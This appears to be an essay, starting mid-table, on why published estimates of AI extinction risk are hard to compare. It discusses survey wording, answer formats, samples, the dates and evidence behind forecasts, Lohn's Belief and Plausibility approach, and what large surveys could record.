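| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Median expert 62% | Average of at least 10% for 18 risks without new measures | Median expert 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passes a virology test | Higher estimated risk in seven of nine models |
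| Material supplied | Definitions and a few background facts | Definitions and scenarios of AI progress | Definitions, severity guide and two scenarios | Scenarios of AI abilities and safeguards | Background pack and AI test results |
| Reasons collected | Optional, from a random subset | Written rationales | Optional, for each judgment | None mentioned in the summary | Written rationale for each estimate |
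| Chance to revise | None | No second round described; one earlier question repeated in wave 8 | Two further rounds, with others' answers and comments | None mentioned in the summary | One further round, after discussion |
| Published record | Anonymised data and all questions | Results, question details and an analysis of rationales | All data and selected reasons | Summary and full study | Summary of reasons, an example model and machine-estimated values |

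## Whether AI risk estimates without these records can be compared

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are far apart, even when the questions look alike.

| Group | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Specialists in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
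| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies face little outside interference | Between 40% and 60% |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people who had come to hear Soares argue that advanced AI could end humanity. The audience's figure is about ten times the one from AI researchers, but the two groups may not have been judging the same danger.

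Kestin and Soares list several other possible reasons for the gap. Audience members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They picked one of seven ranges instead of typing a number, and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. More than two years of AI progress also separated the two surveys. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed to the gap, because the surveys differed in all these ways at once.

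### The argument against direct comparison

The general argument has four steps:

1. A person's probability depends on the evidence they have as well as on their judgment, meaning how they weigh that evidence.
2. Most surveys do not record what evidence respondents used.
3. Answers also depend on the wording of the question and on who takes part.
4. A gap between two surveys may therefore come from evidence, wording, sample or judgment, and the published figures do not show which.

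The second step applies to much of the older literature on AI risk. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on existential hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and AI. All the sources on AI relied at least partly on opinion given without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument.

Two panels with identical judgment can give different estimates because they had different evidence. Suppose one panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% in spring. During the summer, researchers publish a test result that everyone considers twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. This factor of 2 is called the *likelihood ratio*. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the new evidence doubles them to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. The second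 panel answers in autumn and gives this higher estimate. A reader who compares the two numbers may think the second panel is almost twice as worried by the same facts.

Differences in knowledge can also make experts seem more divided than they are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two equally large groups of experts average 2% and 10% because they know about different studies, and that the standard deviation within each group is 3 percentage points. Each group's average is 4 points from the overall average of 6%, so the variance across all the experts is 3² + 4² = 25 and the standard deviation is 5 points. If everyone read all the studies and the two averages met, the standard deviation could fall to 3 points. Almost two thirds of the original variance (16/25) would then have come from differences in what the experts had read.

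Odds also show how much evidence would explain a real gap. The tournament's specialists gave median odds of about 1 to 32, and its superforecasters about 1 to 262. Three independent pieces of evidence that each doubled the odds would move someone from the superforecasters' median to roughly the specialists'. The specialists could easily have known three such things, or both groups could have known the same things and disagreed about their importance.

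### Wording and answer formats

AI Impacts assigned its three extinction questions at random, so differences in sample or evidence are unlikely to explain why the median doubled when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. Taken literally, the two medians cannot both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction.

But the doubled median exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, and about half of each group answered 10% or more, so a small shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%. The share answering 10% or more was only four points higher for the question about control, which could plausibly be chance in groups of this size. Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered that share by six points, more than chance would usually produce, yet the median didn't change.

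Wording has a clearer effect on forecasts of timing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the first AI Impacts survey. The researchers asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and others for the probability that it would happen within a given time, such as 25 years. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 25 years should give matching answers to both, but the two formats produced different results for every forecast in the survey. The researchers averaged the two, so a later survey that used only one format could differ from theirs even if nobody had changed their mind.

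The discrepancy was even larger in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues' respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the corresponding date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a reader might expect the two dates to be close. If one survey had included only the first question and another only the second, their respondents would have appeared to disagree by almost 70 years.

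The Forecasting Research Institute found the most extreme effect when it changed the answer format. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president.

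| Extinction by 2100 | Answer in per cent | Answer as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Moving someone from an estimate of 1 in 30 million to 2% would take about 19 pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The participants received no new evidence about AI.

The institute changed the format and the examples together, so its test cannot show which mattered more. The examples may have acted as anchors, since several were very small. Percentages may also act as anchors, because people who avoid decimals cannot give an answer between 0% and 1%. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute says that, more generally, people often treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it far too much weight when asked to think about it.

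The test did not cover specialists or superforecasters. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected the format to affect them less, because most specialists already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. Comparing a percentage from one expert survey with a "1 in X" answer from another is not justified until someone repeats the test with specialists.

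### Why evidence needs a date

An estimate can go out of date quickly. On 16 August, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, reported that its forecasts had barely changed and that better evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), but it overturned those forecasts 86 days later.

The forecasts concern a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than his colleagues did, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments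 deliberately slowed progress.

The main reason was a single report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even under the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a factor that high by November was less than 4%.

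Someone who found the August and November forecasts without their dates might think they came from two rival groups. With the dates and reasons, the reader can attribute most of the change to the METR report and decide how much to trust that report. It warrants caution because it concerns one company and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A reader who gives the report little weight can start from the August forecast instead.

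The AI Futures Project had published dated reasons before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a different milestone, AI that can replace a company's human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and gave the reasons. Because the milestones differ, a careless reader could also mistake the gap between an April forecast about programmers and an August forecast about researchers for a change of mind.

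A survey with a long response period could mix answers from before and after an important report. On 18 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many people reconsidering their forecasts because of METR's report, although many others remained sceptical. The median of a survey that ran from September to the end of November would have combined opinions formed with and without that evidence. Readers could not tell this from the survey's publication date alone, but they could if it recorded when each person answered.

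Beard and colleagues discuss a study in which Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts about sea-level rise twice, two years apart, without letting them refer to their first answers. An expert whose answer changed might have been guessing both times, or might have learned from two years of new research. Without a record of the evidence behind each answer, readers can't tell which happened, because the dates show only that the expert had time to learn.

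### Would shared evidence bring people together?

In the invented example, the two groups' averages came together after they read the same studies, but real groups may not converge as easily. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tournament that produced the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and neither group materially changed the other's views.

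The two groups still disagreed about AI risk after four months of discussion, which is evidence that a dossier would not produce agreement either. The evidence is indirect, because hearing an opponent's arguments is different from studying a summary that both sides have checked. But the discussion makes it much less likely that the groups disagree because they don't know each other's main arguments, and more likely that they disagree because their judgments differ. Readers can draw that conclusion only because they know the two groups exchanged arguments.

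Estimates can be compared even when they disagree. Suppose one panel's dossier includes the METR report and the panel puts the probability of catastrophe at 12%, while a second panel, whose dossier lacks the report, puts it at 6%. A reader who has both dossiers can see that the missing report might explain the difference. The second panel could then read the report and answer again. If its estimate stayed at 6%, the reader could rule out the missing report as the explanation.

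A dispute over dangerous influenza research shows why it helps to see the parts of an estimate. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that experiments with modified viruses would start a pandemic. According to Beard and colleagues, both groups used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and a failure of biosecurity lets the virus spread, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Publishing the model did not resolve the disagreement, but it lets critics compare the two groups' figures for each step and see where they differ. Critics cannot do this with a survey that collects only a single probability of extinction.

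### When a survey does better without a dossier

Some surveys are meant to find out what a profession thinks rather than to produce the best possible estimate. In these, a team can repeat the same question to the same kind of sample and let respondents rely on what they know. A change in the results then indicates a change in opinion, though not its cause. For example, the steady median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in the AI Impacts surveys is useful to know even without a dossier.

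Comparing estimates across years requires the same sample as well as the same wording. The mean answer to that question fell between 2022 and 2023, but AI Impacts also invited authors from more conferences in 2023. To tell whether opinions changed or the drop came from the wider sample, a reader would need to compare the 2022 results with the 2023 answers of people from the original conferences only.

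Giving respondents a dossier would change the opinions this kind of survey is meant to measure. The Harvard event shows how easily opinions can change. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares gave the same anonymous survey before and after, and 89 people completed both.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
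|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The whole group's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, while the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The ranges made the typical change look larger than it was, since 61% of people did not change their answer.

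The people who knew least changed their answers most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. They may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey had no comparison group and too few self-described experts to support a firm conclusion. Still, about an hour of argument was enough to create a difference between newcomers and experts where none had existed. A dossier given to thousands of AI researchers, most of whom have not thought much about the subject, could have a similar effect.

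Giving experts the same information could also make them think alike. Risk researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel have proposed showing experts the results of every available method before asking for their overall estimates of extinction risk. Beard and colleagues worry that this would blend quite different approaches and lose what is distinctive in each.

A large survey can send a dossier to a random half of its respondents and use the other half to continue the old series. The difference between the halves would show how far opinion depends on what people happen to have read, though not which half was closer to the truth.

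### Reasons that readers can count

Written reasons can reveal causes of disagreement that a dossier would miss, including different interpretations of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth LEAP survey, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, assuming rapid AI progress. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. They disagree partly about when to count AI as the cause, and more evidence about AI might not settle that.

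Respondents' reasons help outsiders compare surveys only if the survey team publishes them and sorts them into defined categories (*codes* them). Ten selected quotations can show that some respondents hold a view, but not how many. If coders found that 60% of respondents in one survey but only 20% in another mentioned AI systems deceiving their developers, that difference might explain a gap between the two medians. Readers could then check whether respondents who gave that reason also gave higher estimates.

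Both surveys would have to use the same categories, and two coders should independently sort some of the same answers to check how often they agree. Even then, broad categories may explain little, as Lorenz and Fritz found. Categories that name particular evidence, such as the METR report, would probably be more useful than general ones such as "technical limits".

### Alternatives to a single probability

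Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability is the wrong tool for a subject with so little evidence. "P(doom)" is a popular term for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to state separately how strong the evidence is on each side and how much they do not know.

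He illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. If you use only the three sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3. All three figures describe the same die, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know about it.

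For AI risk, an expert would split a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. He applies this to a study in which a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.1% and a concerned group gave 25%. Nobody can tell which numbers led to those answers without asking further questions, but the following would fit.

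| | Certainty of catastrophe | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

With these numbers, the groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about the evidence that humanity is safe. Lohn thinks they probably differed about the case for catastrophe too, because the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

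An analyst using Lohn's method also needs to know whether the experts relied on the same evidence, because that determines which rule to use for combining their estimates. Suppose two experts have certainties of 0.045 and 0.06 that a catastrophe will happen, 0.255 and 0.24 that it won't, and ignorance of 0.7 each. If their evidence is independent, a standard rule gives a Belief of 0.078, higher than either expert's own figure because each adds something new. If both have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different rule, which gives 0.052.

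Lohn admits that the available rules can give very different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts have less practice with Belief than with probability. His formula for turning the three numbers into a probability can also mislead. For an expert with a certainty of 0.001 that a catastrophe will happen, no evidence against it and 0.999 ignorance, the formula gives a probability of 0.001/0.001, or 100%. It is therefore better to ask for the three numbers alongside a direct question about probability than instead of one. Lohn recommends that policymakers continue to ask for probabilities and add two questions, one about how strong the evidence for the outcome is and one about how strong the evidence against it is.

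### The least a large survey could record

Beard and colleagues informally rated ten ways of estimating existential risk. They put structured methods such as Delphi and IDEA above simple opinion surveys for rigour, usefulness and handling of uncertainty. They singled out AI as a subject that needed structured methods because unstructured surveys were so common. They gave a low rating to methods that weight experts by past performance, such as the classical model, because existential catastrophes are unprecedented.

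Researchers have since used Delphi and IDEA to study AI risks, but these methods take time and expertise, and Beard and colleagues rated them low for accessibility. A team cannot easily put thousands of researchers through two rounds of estimates and a discussion. But it could record enough information to help readers narrow down why estimates differ.

| Possible cause of a gap | What the team would record | Extra work for respondents |
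|---|---|---|
| Wording and format | Every version of the question, the answer format, any examples and who received which version | None |
| Sample | Whom the team invited, how many answered, and separate results for a group included in every edition | None |
| Assumptions | What respondents should assume about AI progress and government action, or an instruction to allow for all possibilities | One or two sentences to read |
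| Date | The date of each answer and any major developments while the survey was open | None |
| Evidence | Any material supplied, and which items on a short list of reports and arguments each respondent already knew | One question with boxes to tick |
| Judgment | The strongest reason for a higher estimate and the strongest for a lower one, coded and linked to the anonymous figures | Two short answers from a random subset |
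| Ignorance | Ratings of the strength of the evidence for and against the outcome | Two ratings |

AI Impacts already publishes its questions and anonymised data, so its surveys would need only a few additions. The random subset asked for reasons need not be large. If 300 people gave reasons and 30% of them mentioned a particular argument, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The team should also report how many people in the subset declined to answer.

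The list of reports could be especially useful. Suppose that in each of two surveys, people who have read a certain report average 9.5% and people who haven't average 5%. If 10% of respondents in one survey and 90% in the other have read it, the overall averages will be 5.45% and 9.05%. This 3.6-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of people who have read the report, but a reader could see that only if the surveys had recorded which respondents had read it.

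Higher risk estimates among people who had read the report would not prove that it had changed their minds, since people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it. Only randomly assigning people to read the report could settle whether it did. A short list of evidence will also miss items that the survey team has not heard of, so it should include space for respondents to add their own.

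Apart from the practical obstacles, Beard and colleagues believe that researchers often leave out their reasoning and uncertainty to protect their reputations, because clear reasoning makes mistakes easier to find and admitted uncertainty can make an estimate seem less credible. Anonymity reduces this problem for respondents, but it doesn't protect the survey team. A fuller record would make the team's mistakes easier to find, as the Forecasting Research Institute discovered when a reader used its published question to correct its report.
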